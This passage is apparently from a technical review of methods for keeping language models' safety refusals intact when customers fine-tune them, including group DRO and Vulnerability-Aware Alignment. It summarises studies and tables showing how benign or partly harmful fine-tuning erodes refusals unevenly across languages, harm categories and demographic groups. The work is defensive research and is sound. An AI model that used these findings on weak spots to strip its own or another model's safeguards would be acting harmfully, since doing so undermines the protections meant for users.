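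Discarding examples also lost only 1.5 points without early stopping or a strong penalty. The theorems about reweighting suggest this is because removing examples changes the set the model eventually fits. Changing only their weights leaves that set the same, so a model that fits every example may end up the same whatever the weights are.

More recent work shows that subgroup balance does not always matter. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on image and text datasets of fixed size, varying one subgroup's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model performed equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none of them. Neither a subgroup's share of the earlier training data nor the model's initial performance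 on that subgroup consistently predicted which subgroups would benefit from a larger share.

The distance between the pre-trained model's internal representations of the subgroups was a better predictor. Alloula and colleagues proved one case of this. If two subgroups have nearly the same representations within each class, changing their shares of the training data and retraining the last layer has about the same effect on both. This result counts against the assumption that a badly performing group always needs more weight. To decide whether to rebalance categories of harmful request, a developer could first measure the distances between their representations.

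Retraining only the last layer is another alternative that takes little compute. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced the standard version at about the same time as Nguyen and colleagues developed theirs. The standard method trains a network on the average loss, then fits a new last layer to held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every group. This works if the network has already learned the reliable features and the only problem is that the last layer relies too much on the misleading ones.

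Later studies reported gains from retraining the last layer even when the held-out data was as imbalanced as the training data, which would have made group labels unnecessary. Hill and colleagues re-examined this in 2025 and found that the gains depended on the group balance of the held-out data. When that balance matched the training data, retraining did not improve on average-loss training. Two methods that seemed to need no group labels had improved the balance indirectly, one by balancing classes and the other by upweighting examples that the first model fitted badly. The measurements did not support the team's first hypothesis, that training examples of the same class had collapsed to nearly identical representations while held-out examples had not.

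This is compatible with the finding that unseen examples are crucial. Nguyen and colleagues used group DRO on both seen and unseen examples, so their comparison shows that reweighting works better on unseen data. Hill and colleagues show that unseen data without better balance is not enough. Together, the results favour collecting a small, balanced set of unseen examples for the last stage of training.

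The broadest comparison of these methods, *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), is now more than three years old. It tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training over 10,000 models. The algorithms improved robustness under some kinds of shift between groups but not others, and higher worst-group accuracy came with worse results on other important measures. Choosing models by their accuracy on their worst class worked surprisingly well, even without group labels. For refusals, the classes could be requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer. This criterion would rule out a model that refuses everything, but it would not reveal a weakness on one kind of harmful request.

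### Tests on fine-tuned language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers and small language models such as BERT. Two studies from 2026 applied group DRO to newer language models, but neither was about refusals.

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a small experiment on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model solved 33.9% of problems in the worst group at the first attempt. One version of group DRO raised this to 37.7%, but its weights became concentrated on about 12 groups. Another version, which tracked each group's difficulty with a corrected running average, kept about 24 groups active and reached 39.6%. This smoothing seems to have helped, although the two versions differ by less than two percentage points.

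The results for supervised fine-tuning are less encouraging. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama models to label sentences in messages between patients and clinicians. The training data had 1,268 sentences, and the groups were nine types of communication, some of them rare. The table gives the F1 score for these types, which combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds.

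| Model size | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 77.9 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| 3 billion | 78.9 | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| 8 billion | 78.6 | 76.9 | 79.8 |
| 70 billion | 79.2 | 80.0 | 81.5 |

Group DRO made the three smaller models worse and helped only the largest. Fodeh and colleagues blame noisy batch losses and weight spread over groups that are not really hard. STaR-DRO, their alternative, therefore uses a running average of each group's loss and can set a group's weight q_g to exactly zero. It then converts the weights into bounded multipliers. With G groups, the multiplier for group g is

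$$m_g = 1 + (U-1)\,e_g^{\gamma}, \qquad e_g = \max\left(0, \frac{G q_g - 1}{G-1}\right),$$

where U is an upper limit, between 10 and 30 in these experiments, and γ is 0.75. If one of nine groups holds half the total weight and U is 10, its multiplier is about 5.8. A group with an equal share or less keeps a multiplier of 1, so its examples still contribute to training. Reweighting starts only in the second of three passes through the data.

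On the 3-billion-parameter model, STaR-DRO scored 1.1 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning. Removing the running average almost eliminated the gain, and removing the bounded multipliers made the model do worse than with ordinary fine-tuning. The main comparison did not include a model trained on balanced data, so it is unclear whether the more complicated method was necessary.

In the same tests, standard group DRO lowered the average validation loss from 0.313 to 0.286 on rare groups and from 0.358 to 0.332 on frequent ones, but the F1 score fell by 2.1 points. The loss covers every token of the output, including punctuation and formatting, while the score depends only on the labels. In safety training, too, a group's loss could fall because the model has learned the wording of its refusals better, even if it refuses no more often.

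## Is safety forgotten unevenly, and can the weak spots be found in advance?

The most direct measurements of uneven forgetting involve judgements about social groups, not refusals. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a safety task and then on a capability task, and measured how much safety-task accuracy the model lost for each group.

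### Biased forgetting

Let θ_A be the model after the safety task and θ_AB the model after both tasks. The forgetting for group g, and its biased forgetting, are

$$F_g = \text{Acc}_g(\theta_A) - \text{Acc}_g(\theta_{AB}), \qquad B_g = F_g - F,$$

where F is the forgetting over the whole safety task. A group with a biased forgetting of 5 lost five percentage points more accuracy than the task as a whole.

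Two of the safety tasks had group labels. In ToxiGenQA, the model labels statements about 13 demographic groups as toxic or not toxic. In BBQ, it answers multiple-choice questions that may prompt a stereotyped answer, in nine categories such as age and religion. The later tasks were ARC (school science questions), CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and CommonsenseQA 2 (yes-or-no questions of the same kind). Each task had about 2,240 training examples. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

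| Safety task | Later task | Average loss | Loss in the worst group | Largest biased forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGenQA | ARC | 6.9 | 14.3 | 7.4 |
| ToxiGenQA | CommonsenseQA | 4.0 | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| ToxiGenQA | CommonsenseQA 2 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 10.1 |
| BBQ | ARC | 43.5 | 48.0 | 4.5 |
| BBQ | CommonsenseQA | 46.9 | 49.0 | 2.1 |
| BBQ | CommonsenseQA 2 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 4.4 |

On ToxiGenQA, the model lost the most accuracy on statements about Muslims after each of the three later tasks. Statements about Jewish people and Native Americans were among the five worst categories each time. On BBQ, the worst category was age after two of the tasks and sexual orientation after the third.

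Relative to the average loss, forgetting was most uneven when the model forgot little. After fine-tuning on ARC and CommonsenseQA, the worst ToxiGenQA group lost more than twice as much accuracy as the average. After fine-tuning on CommonsenseQA, accuracy on BBQ fell by nearly half in every category, so a developer who protected only the worst category would have gained almost nothing. Even the largest figure, 10.1 points, comes from a model whose ToxiGenQA accuracy had fallen to 53%, little better than guessing between two answers.

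Ung and colleagues started from the base model because a chat model's refusals could have interfered with their measurements. Their results therefore concern how well a model judges toxicity and bias, a skill it might forget differently from refusing. In their third safety task, SaFeRDialogues, the model writes its own replies to criticism of an unsafe remark earlier in a conversation. Safety on this task, scored by a toxicity classifier, fell by less than five points after every later task, but the task's examples have no group labels.

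### Why some behaviour might be easier to lose

Ung and colleagues connect forgetting with the shape of the loss around the trained model. If safety training has converged, a small change Δθ in the parameters raises the safety loss by approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\, \Delta\theta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(H)\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2,$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the safety loss and ρ(H) is its largest eigenvalue, which measures the steepest curvature. At a sharp minimum, where ρ(H) is large, even a small change can raise the loss a lot. ToxiGenQA and BBQ had sharper minima than any of the capability tasks, while SaFeRDialogues did not. Across the six tasks, curvature accounted for 85% of the variance in average forgetting.

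This comparison covers only six tasks, and it is between tasks rather than between groups within a task. Chen and colleagues found something similar for individual safety examples. When they perturbed an aligned model's weights, its loss rose more on the examples it later forgot than on the rest. A developer can measure this sensitivity before releasing a model, so it may be a way to find weak spots without seeing the customer's data.

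But the bound is for the worst direction, and the customer's data determine which direction the parameters actually move in. Suppose the loss of one group has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, while a second group has a curvature of 10 in both. If fine-tuning moves the parameters only in the second direction, the second group's loss rises ten times as much as the first's, even though the first group has the sharper minimum. The customer also influences how far the parameters move. In experiments by Ung and colleagues, a higher learning rate on the later task led to more forgetting.

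### Harm categories and languages

Some evidence suggests that refusals protect unevenly even before anyone fine-tunes the model. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the computation an attacker needs to get a harmful answer, and found that it varied up to about fivefold between categories of harm within a single model. Reinforcement learning for safety raised the computation needed overall but left some categories disproportionately easy to attack. This doesn't show which categories fine-tuning would weaken most. Qi and colleagues did find differences between categories after benign fine-tuning, but in models that are now obsolete.

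Comparisons between languages provide better evidence. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless English examples into eight other languages. They used each version to fine-tune six models from the Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families, with up to 4 billion parameters, then gave the models 440 harmful requests in English and in the fine-tuning language. The table shows compliance rates before and after fine-tuning for the smallest model in each family.

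| Model | Fine-tuning language | English requests | Requests in the fine-tuning language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
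| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

The same Hindi examples made Llama-3.2-1B more compliant in English and less compliant in Hindi. With gentler fine-tuning, its compliance in Hindi rose slightly instead, to 25.3%. The falls in Qwen3-0.6B's compliance may reflect general damage, since the model also complied with fewer harmless requests.

Larger models changed less overall, but still unevenly. English fine-tuning hardly changed how often Gemma-3-4B complied with English requests, whereas Portuguese fine-tuning made it comply with four times as many Portuguese ones. A developer who tested only in English would have missed this. Languages are easy to name and label, so they would suit group DRO. But which language loses the most safety depends on the model, the customer's language and the training settings.

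A model can also look safe in a language at release, then lose more safety in that language than in others when it is fine-tuned. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic safety classifier then judged the model's answers to 291 harmful prompts, each in four languages.

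| Language | Flagged before fine-tuning | Change in flagged answers | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.9% | +0.9 points | −5.3 points |
| Korean | 5.2% | +12.7 points | −10.3 points |
| Chinese | 8.6% | +4.4 points | −8.1 points |
| Swahili | 6.2% | +0.3 points | −9.3 points |

Korean had the lowest rate of flagged answers before fine-tuning and the highest afterwards. Worst-group training based on the earlier rates would have concentrated on Chinese. Korean's rate rose about as much when the training data contained no Korean, so a developer could not have predicted the rise from the languages in the customer's data either. But on a second set of harmful prompts, the difference between Korean and Chinese was too small to detect.

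The classifier seems to have overestimated the rise. Three native Korean readers from outside the team judged the answers without knowing which version of the model had written each one. All three found an increase, but it was only about 40% to 75% as large as the classifier's. A fourth reader, one of the researchers, found none. The classifier also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the Korean answers to harmless prompts after fine-tuning, so it was probably reacting partly to a change in style. A developer who relies on a classifier to find the worst group might therefore pick the group whose answers it misclassifies most often.

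### Do the same weak spots appear after different tasks?

If the weak spots stay the same from task to task, a developer can find them by simulating one customer's fine-tuning. Ung and colleagues compared their group rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of group pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and unrelated ones average 0. The paper reports three of the six possible comparisons (0.69, 0.46 and 0.72), and the other three can be calculated from its published rankings.

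| Safety task | Later tasks compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGenQA | ARC and CommonsenseQA | 0.69 | 66 of 78 |
| ToxiGenQA | ARC and CommonsenseQA 2 | 0.46 | 57 of 78 |
| ToxiGenQA | CommonsenseQA and CommonsenseQA 2 | 0.41 | 55 of 78 |
| BBQ | ARC and CommonsenseQA 2 | 0.72 | 31 of 36 |
| BBQ | ARC and CommonsenseQA | 0.11 | 20 of 36 |
| BBQ | CommonsenseQA and CommonsenseQA 2 | 0.06 | 19 of 36 |

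With random rankings, tau would have a standard deviation of about 0.21 for 13 groups and 0.27 for nine. The values of 0.69 and 0.72 are very unlikely to be chance, those of 0.46 and 0.41 are about two standard deviations from zero, and the last two are consistent with unrelated rankings. Sexual orientation was the second least forgotten BBQ category after fine-tuning on ARC but the most forgotten after fine-tuning on CommonsenseQA, so simulating one task would have poorly predicted forgetting after the other. The error would have mattered little here, because the categories differed by only a few points.

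Even the high values may overstate how predictable forgetting is. Both rankings in each comparison are based on drops from the same safety-trained model's accuracy. If that model scored well on one group partly by luck, that group would seem to have lost more accuracy after every later task.

Chen and colleagues tested predictability on individual safety examples. They fine-tuned an aligned model on a customer's task mixed with some harmful data, and checked its answer to each safety example at T points during training. The forgetting count of example i is

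$$\text{ForgotNum}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{I}\left(\text{HS}_i^t > \text{HS}_i^0\right),$$

where HS is 1 if a moderation model classes the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise, and the indicator 𝕀 is 1 when the condition in brackets holds. An example that starts out safe and has a harmful answer at three checks has a count of 3. Examples with a count above zero are the vulnerable ones.

They compared three runs on film-review sentiment with harmful shares of 0%, 10% and 20%, then three runs on different tasks (sentiment, school mathematics and news topics), each with a harmful share of 10%. Let n_k be the number of examples that the model forgot in run k, and n_all the number that it forgot in all three runs. The overlap is

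$$\text{overlap} = \frac{n_{\text{all}}}{\min_k n_k}.$$

In the runs with harmful data, the model forgot roughly twice as many examples as in the benign run. Chen and colleagues report that the forgotten examples overlapped heavily in both comparisons, and conclude that the same examples are vulnerable whatever the task or the share of harmful data. Their training method therefore simulates only one customer.

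They do not report how much overlap chance alone would produce. If each run independently forgot a random set of examples, the expected overlap would be the product of the two larger shares of forgotten examples. That would be 9% if every run forgot 30% of examples and 36% if every run forgot 60%. Counting an example as forgotten after a single harmful answer makes these shares larger. If every example had the same 5% chance of a harmful answer at each of ten checks, about 40% of them would count as forgotten, even though all were equally fragile.

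An overlap well above that level would still have more than one possible explanation. All three runs on different tasks included harmful examples from the same dataset, BeaverTails, so the shared losses might come from that data rather than the tasks. The moderation model might also misjudge answers to the same prompts every time. Comparing several benign tasks would remove the first problem.

Repeating one task with different random seeds would also help, because two runs on the same data may not forget the same examples. Among the 138 fine-tuned models of Cao and colleagues, compliance rates differed by a median of 5 points, and by as much as 26, between runs that differed only in their seed. The overlap in forgotten examples between such runs would indicate the most agreement a developer could expect between different tasks.

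### When the damage depends on the customer's data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, argue that safety training lasts longer when its examples are unlike the data used in later fine-tuning. They ranked 7,774 safety examples by similarity to a customer's data, using internal representations from a model without safety training. They then trained base models on ordinary conversations mixed with the 5,000 most similar safety examples, the 5,000 least similar or a random 5,000. The table shows harmfulness scores after fine-tuning on the customer's data. SAMSum is a collection of chat conversations with summaries.

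| Model | Customer's data | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 100 harmful examples | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

On both benign datasets, models trained on the safety examples least similar to the customer's data had harmful scores 3.3 to 10.3 points lower than models trained on the most similar ones. The largest gap is partly misleading because the Llama-2-13B models already differed before the customer's fine-tuning, with average harmful scores of 16.7% for the most similar examples and 10.3% for the least similar. For Llama-2-7B, the number of safety examples mattered more than their similarity. With all 7,774 examples, its harmful score was 32.3% after fine-tuning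 on Alpaca and 29.7% after SAMSum, lower than with any subset.

In the results of Ung and colleagues, accuracy similarly fell more when the fine-tuning task had the same answer format as the safety test. ToxiGenQA and CommonsenseQA 2 both have two possible answers, and fine-tuning on CommonsenseQA 2 lowered ToxiGenQA accuracy by 38 points, compared with 7 and 4 points for the other two fine-tuning tasks. BBQ, ARC and CommonsenseQA all use letters as answers, and fine-tuning on either ARC or CommonsenseQA lowered BBQ accuracy more (43 and 47 points) than fine-tuning on CommonsenseQA 2 did (14 points). Ung and colleagues mention task similarity as a possible influence but did not deliberately vary it.

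If safety examples that resemble the fine-tuning data are also forgotten more than others in the same set, the weak group will change with the customer. A company that trains a model to write numbered instructions might weaken refusals of "how to" requests, while one that trains it on summaries might weaken refusals of requests to rewrite hateful text. Hsiung and colleagues did not test this, because they measured average harm and not which requests each model stopped refusing. They advise choosing, for each customer, a model whose safety data differ from the customer's data. A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself could do this, but a developer that publishes one set of weights could not.

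### Poorly learned examples or a general weakening?

Chen and colleagues believe that vulnerable examples are ones the model learned badly, because they are a minority of the safety data and average-loss training gives them too little influence. If so, training harder on them should help. The alternative is that fine-tuning weakens something that all refusals depend on.

These explanations are hard to separate because both can produce a large overlap between the refusals lost to different tasks. Suppose request i starts with a margin m_i, fine-tuning subtracts d_i from it, and the model keeps refusing as long as m_i is larger than d_i. Poorly learned requests start with small margins. A general weakening reduces every margin, and if it reduces them all equally, the model first stops refusing the requests with the smallest margins. With margins of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, a task that subtracts 0.3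 removes one refusal, and a task that subtracts 0.6 removes that one and another. All of the milder task's losses also occur under the harsher task, so the overlap is 100%. Under either explanation, the developer could help by raising the small margins. Predicting which refusals will be lost becomes difficult only if d_i differs between requests in ways that change from task to task.

In the study by Cao and colleagues, classifiers could still recognise harmful requests from the model's activations at the end of the request. A second set of classifiers used the activations one step before the answer begins, where the model's inclination to refuse is easier to detect. At that step, the separation between harmful and harmless requests fell to a median of 38% of its original size in versions that had become at least 10 points more compliant, but only to 87% in the other versions.

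On a scale where the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones average 1, the harmful requests that the weakened models complied with fell to a median of 0.39. Those they still refused fell to 0.62, while harmless requests stayed at 0. Fine-tuning had therefore weakened the signal for harmful requests in general, including those the models still refused. This doesn't prove that the weaker signal caused the loss of refusals, because Cao and colleagues did not intervene on the signal.

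The size of the drop varied widely between requests. Before fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.97 on both a request about stealing personal information and one about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Afterwards, it scored 0.99 on the first and 0.30 on the second. The model still declined both, but for the second it gave a warning instead of its stock refusal.

Classifier scores from the original models were a poor guide to which refusals would disappear after fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues measured how well the scores separate requests a fine-tuned model complies with from those it still refuses, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separation was between 0.70 and 0.96 using scores from the fine-tuned models, depending on the model, but only between 0.45 and 0.68 using scores from the original models. Most of the refusals that disappeared had not looked borderline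 at release, which counts against the view that they were simply learned badly. However, a classifier's score is only one way to measure a refusal's margin, and sensitivity to weight perturbations might predict better.

Studies also disagree about what is lost. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the problem as catastrophic forgetting, the general tendency of neural networks to lose earlier training when they learn something new. In its experiments, training on mathematics, sentiment or code made Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B easier to attack, but in the newer models that Cao and colleagues tested, training on mathematics mostly left refusal intact. *RefusalGuard* (2026) argues that generic forgetting is not enough to explain the loss. In its experiments, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples moved the directions in the model's activations that control refusal, and harmful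 requests activated the original directions less and less.

The best evidence for a general weakening comes from harmless data that train a model against its own tendency to refuse. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) took 100 harmless Alpaca examples and rewrote each prompt in four versions, each more likely to be refused than the last, while keeping the original harmless answer. It then fine-tuned the model on each version and scored the model's answers to harmful requests that were not in the training data.

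| Prompts | Refusal rate before fine-tuning | Harmfulness score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | not given | 1.00 |
| Rewrite 1 | 6% | 1.07 |
| Rewrite 2 | 18% | 1.62 |
| Rewrite 3 | 49% | 1.72 |
| Rewrite 4 | 88% | 2.03 |

The score before fine-tuning was 1.01. The answers were the same every time, so the damage depended on how strongly the model had been inclined to refuse the prompts. Learning to answer those prompts made it less safe on other requests. A customer's data could have the same effect if it contains many harmless questions that sound dangerous, as medical or security data might.

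The Tiny Aya results also suggest that some safety losses are general and others are specific to certain languages. Refusals fell by 5 to 10 points in all four languages, including Swahili, which was not in the training data, but flagged answers rose mainly in Korean. A model that stops refusing does not always give a harmful answer, so groups with similar drops in refusals can differ much more in the resulting harm. However, Nikkumbh and colleagues also found their classifier less reliable in Swahili.

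A developer looking for weak spots in advance will probably learn more from simulated fine-tuning than from the original model's losses or scores, because the simulation shows directly which refusals disappear. If the damage depends on the data and the seed, simulating one customer's fine-tuning is not enough. It would be safer to simulate fine-tuning on several benign tasks and some harmful ones, repeat each with different seeds, and give extra weight only to examples that the model forgets in most runs.

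## Group DRO applied to safety alignment

Vulnerability-Aware Alignment (VAA), which Chen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, combines simulated fine-tuning with group DRO. The developer first fine-tunes an ordinary safety-trained model as a customer might, and records which safe answers it no longer gives. The developer then runs the alignment stage with group DRO over two groups, the examples with lost answers and the rest. VAA resembles Just Train Twice, where a first model's mistakes determine which examples get more weight in training a second model, but in VAA the mistakes appear only after the first model is fine-tuned.

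### Forming the groups by simulation

In the first stage, the developer fine-tunes a safety-trained model on Alpaca, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data, and calculates the forgetting count of every safety example. Examples with a count above zero form the vulnerable group, and the rest form the invulnerable group.

The method doesn't require anyone to define categories of request, so it avoids the main practical difficulty with group DRO. But it assumes that Alpaca is a good enough substitute for whatever data the customer fine-tunes on, and the evidence that the same examples are vulnerable after fine-tuning on different tasks is weaker than Chen and colleagues suggest.

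The labels are also coarse, because an example that turns harmful once gets the same label as one that turns harmful at every check. Chen and colleagues do not report the number of checks, which affects how many examples are in the vulnerable group. They call the division relatively simple and suggest a continuous measure of vulnerability, perhaps one based on the model's uncertainty, which might make the simulation unnecessary.

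Forgetting counts also misclassify examples that the model never learned. An example that the safety-trained model already answers harmfully has a forgetting count of zero, so it joins the invulnerable group, whereas Just Train Twice would give it extra weight. There are probably few such examples after several passes through the safety data, but the simulation cannot identify them.

### A loss that includes a shift of the weights

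In the second stage, VAA replaces the mean loss L_i of each group with a mixture of two losses:

$$f_i(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,L_i(\theta) + \lambda\,L_i(\theta+\epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i = \alpha\,\frac{\nabla L_i(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L_i(\theta)\rVert}.$$

The first is the ordinary loss. The second is the loss after the model's weights have moved a distance α in the direction that raises the group's loss fastest. This shift simulates the change a customer's fine-tuning will make. Chen and colleagues call it a worst-case shift, though it only approximates the worst one, using the slope of the loss at the current weights.

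During training, λ rises from 0 to 1, so the model first learns to give safe answers and then learns to keep giving them when its weights move. In practice, the algorithm applies the shift at each step with a probability that rises from 0% to 100%. A step without the shift needs one backward pass (the computation that produces the gradient) and a step with it needs two, so the average is about 1.5 per step.

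The shifted loss helps when the training loss vanishes. Suppose that both groups have an ordinary loss of only 0.001, so group DRO has no basis for prioritising either one, but that the loss around the current weights curves upwards more steeply for the first group (second derivative 100) than for the second (10). If the loss is quadratic, a shift of α = 0.1 raises the first group's loss to about 0.55 and the second's to about 0.07. The groups' losses now differ, and the first group supplies a large gradient.

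This works because the formula divides the gradient by its own length. The shift always has length α, however small the gradient has become. For a group with very small loss,

$$L_i(\theta+\epsilon_i) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,u^{\top} H_i\, u,$$

where H_i is the matrix of second derivatives of the group's loss and u is the direction of the shift. The shifted loss disappears only if the loss is flat over a distance α in that direction, in which case the model has already become robust to that shift.

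This could matter for refusals during much of the training. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* suggests that formulaic refusals are easy to fit, so their ordinary loss may vanish well before VAA finishes its five passes through its safety data. The theorems by Zhai and colleagues also don't apply to VAA, because they cover only reweighting an ordinary loss and VAA uses a shifted one.

The protection depends on α and on the direction of the shift. The paper does not report the value of α. If α is much smaller than the movement that a customer's fine-tuning causes, surviving the shift is little evidence that the safety behaviour will survive fine-tuning. The direction comes from the safety examples, and a customer's data may move the weights in a different direction.

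### How the sampler chooses a group

Group DRO as Sagawa and colleagues wrote it picks groups uniformly and multiplies each gradient by the group's weight. VAA uses the weights as sampling probabilities instead, so the model sees more examples from the group with the higher loss. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw group i with probability q_i, and draw examples from it.
2. Compute the shift ε_i and the mixed loss f_i.
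3. Calculate the reward r_i = f_i / q_i.
4. Multiply q_i by exp(η_q r_i), then divide both probabilities by their sum.
5. Move the model's weights against the gradient of f_i.

Both probabilities start at one half. The rule comes from an optimisation problem in which the sampler looks for the probabilities

$$q^{(t)} = \arg\max_{q}\left\{\eta_q \sum_i q_i f_i - \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{q_i^{(t-1)}}\right\}.$$

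The first term favours the group with the higher loss, and the second penalises large changes from the previous probabilities. The solution is

$$q_i^{(t)} = \frac{q_i^{(t-1)}\exp(\eta_q f_i)}{\sum_j q_j^{(t-1)}\exp(\eta_q f_j)}.$$

(One intermediate line of the published derivation has the sign of the first term reversed, which would favour the easier group. The final rule has the correct sign.)

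This solution needs the loss of both groups at every step, but the algorithm measures only the loss of the group it has drawn. Dividing f_i by q_i corrects for this, because group i then gets a reward of f_i / q_i with probability q_i and zero otherwise, so its average reward is f_i. The correction comes from EXP3, an algorithm for choosing among slot machines when the player sees only the chosen machine's payout.

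The average is right, but single rewards can be very large. Suppose both groups have a loss of 1, one of them has a sampling probability of 2%, and η_q is 0.1. When the algorithm happens to draw that group, the reward is 50, the multiplier is e⁵ ≈ 148, and the probability jumps from 2% to 75% in one step, although neither group is harder than the other. Without the division, it would have risen to 2.2%. In general, the reward has a standard deviation of

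$$f_i\sqrt{\frac{1}{q_i}-1},$$

which equals the loss itself at a probability of one half and seven times the loss at 2%. EXP3 in its original form limits the problem by mixing in some uniform sampling, which keeps every probability above a minimum. The published algorithm for VAA has no such minimum, so its stability depends on a small enough η_q, whose value the paper also leaves out. With two groups this may be manageable. With 100 categories of request, each would start at 1%, and large jumps would be possible from the first step.

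The sampler also picks groups by their mixed loss, regardless of which group is vulnerable. If the invulnerable group had longer or more varied answers, it could have the higher loss and receive most of the draws. Chen and colleagues argue that training ends with both groups at an equal loss, but this requires that both groups can reach the same loss. They do not report the sampling probabilities during training, so it is unclear how much extra training the model received on the vulnerable examples.

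### Results on four customer tasks

Chen and colleagues aligned Llama 7B on 2,000 safety examples derived from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful prompts with safe and unsafe answers. They then fine-tuned it on four tasks: film-review sentiment (SST-2), news topics (AG News), school mathematics (GSM8K) and general instructions (AlpacaEval). Each fine-tuning dataset had 1,000 examples, or 700 for AlpacaEval, and 10% of them were harmful. The team trained all of the model's weights in both stages as a severe test, because this may do more damage than LoRA.

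They compared VAA with average-loss training and three earlier alignment-stage defences. Vaccine trains the model to withstand disturbances to its internal representations, while RepNoise and Booster use harmful examples to make harmful answers harder to relearn. The table gives the harmful score after fine-tuning and, in the last column, the mean accuracy on the customer's tasks.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Mean harmful score | Mean task accuracy |
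|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 32.87% | 33.07% | 41.63% | 30.48% | 34.51% | 56.23% |
| RepNoise | 27.89% | 27.29% | 41.83% | 34.66% | 32.92% | 54.30% |
| Vaccine | 27.69% | 30.28% | 34.66% | 32.47% | 31.28% | 54.96% |
| Booster | 25.90% | 31.87% | 41.04% | 40.24% | 34.76% | 56.15% |
| VAA | 20.00% | 21.12% | 31.08% | 27.09% | 24.82% | 56.77% |

VAA had the lowest harmful score on every task, without lowering average accuracy on the customer's tasks. Compared with average-loss training, it lowered the harmful score by 10.6 to 12.9 points on three tasks but by only 3.4 points on AlpacaEval, the task closest to general use. The model trained with VAA still answered about a quarter of the harmful prompts harmfully. On SST-2, VAA kept its advantage when the harmful share of the customer's data changed. Its harmful score was 12.4% with entirely benign data, compared with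 23.1% for average-loss training, and 25.3% with a harmful share of 20%, compared with 38.8%.

All these figures describe models after fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues do not report harmful scores from before it, so a lower final score could mean that VAA preserved more of the model's safety or that it made the model safer before fine-tuning began. The scores after different lengths of fine-tuning on SST-2 give some evidence about which explanation is right.

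| Method | After 1 pass | After 3 passes | After 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 27.69% | 31.67% | 32.87% |
| VAA | 14.60% | 19.20% | 20.00% |

Between the first pass and the fifth, the harmful score rose by 5.2 points with average-loss training and by 5.4 points with VAA, so VAA's whole advantage was already there after one pass. VAA may have prevented a large loss at the start, or the two models may have differed before fine-tuning on the customer's data began. A customer would welcome the lower score either way, but only the first explanation concerns safety retention. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) raises a similar problem with another defence, Antibody, whose alignment stage changes both the objective and the number of passes, making it hard to say why the model is safer before an attack.

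Chen and colleagues also trained a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, reusing the groups they had found on a Llama model instead of running a new simulation. After five passes of fine-tuning, its harmful score was 22.1% with VAA and 33.1% with average-loss training. They take this as strong support for the idea that the same examples are vulnerable in different models. However, they did not train Qwen using VAA's shifted loss with no groups or with random ones, so the borrowed groups may have contributed little to the improvement.

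### How much do the groups contribute?

On Llama 7B there is such a comparison, for the SST-2 task.

| Version | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 32.87% | 91.00% |
| VAA without groups | 26.42% | 90.08% |
| VAA | 20.00% | 91.00% |
| VAA with 10% of examples swapped between groups | 21.08% | 91.20% |
| Samples from the vulnerable group only | 29.26% | 90.15% |
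| Samples from the invulnerable group only | 33.98% | 91.20% |
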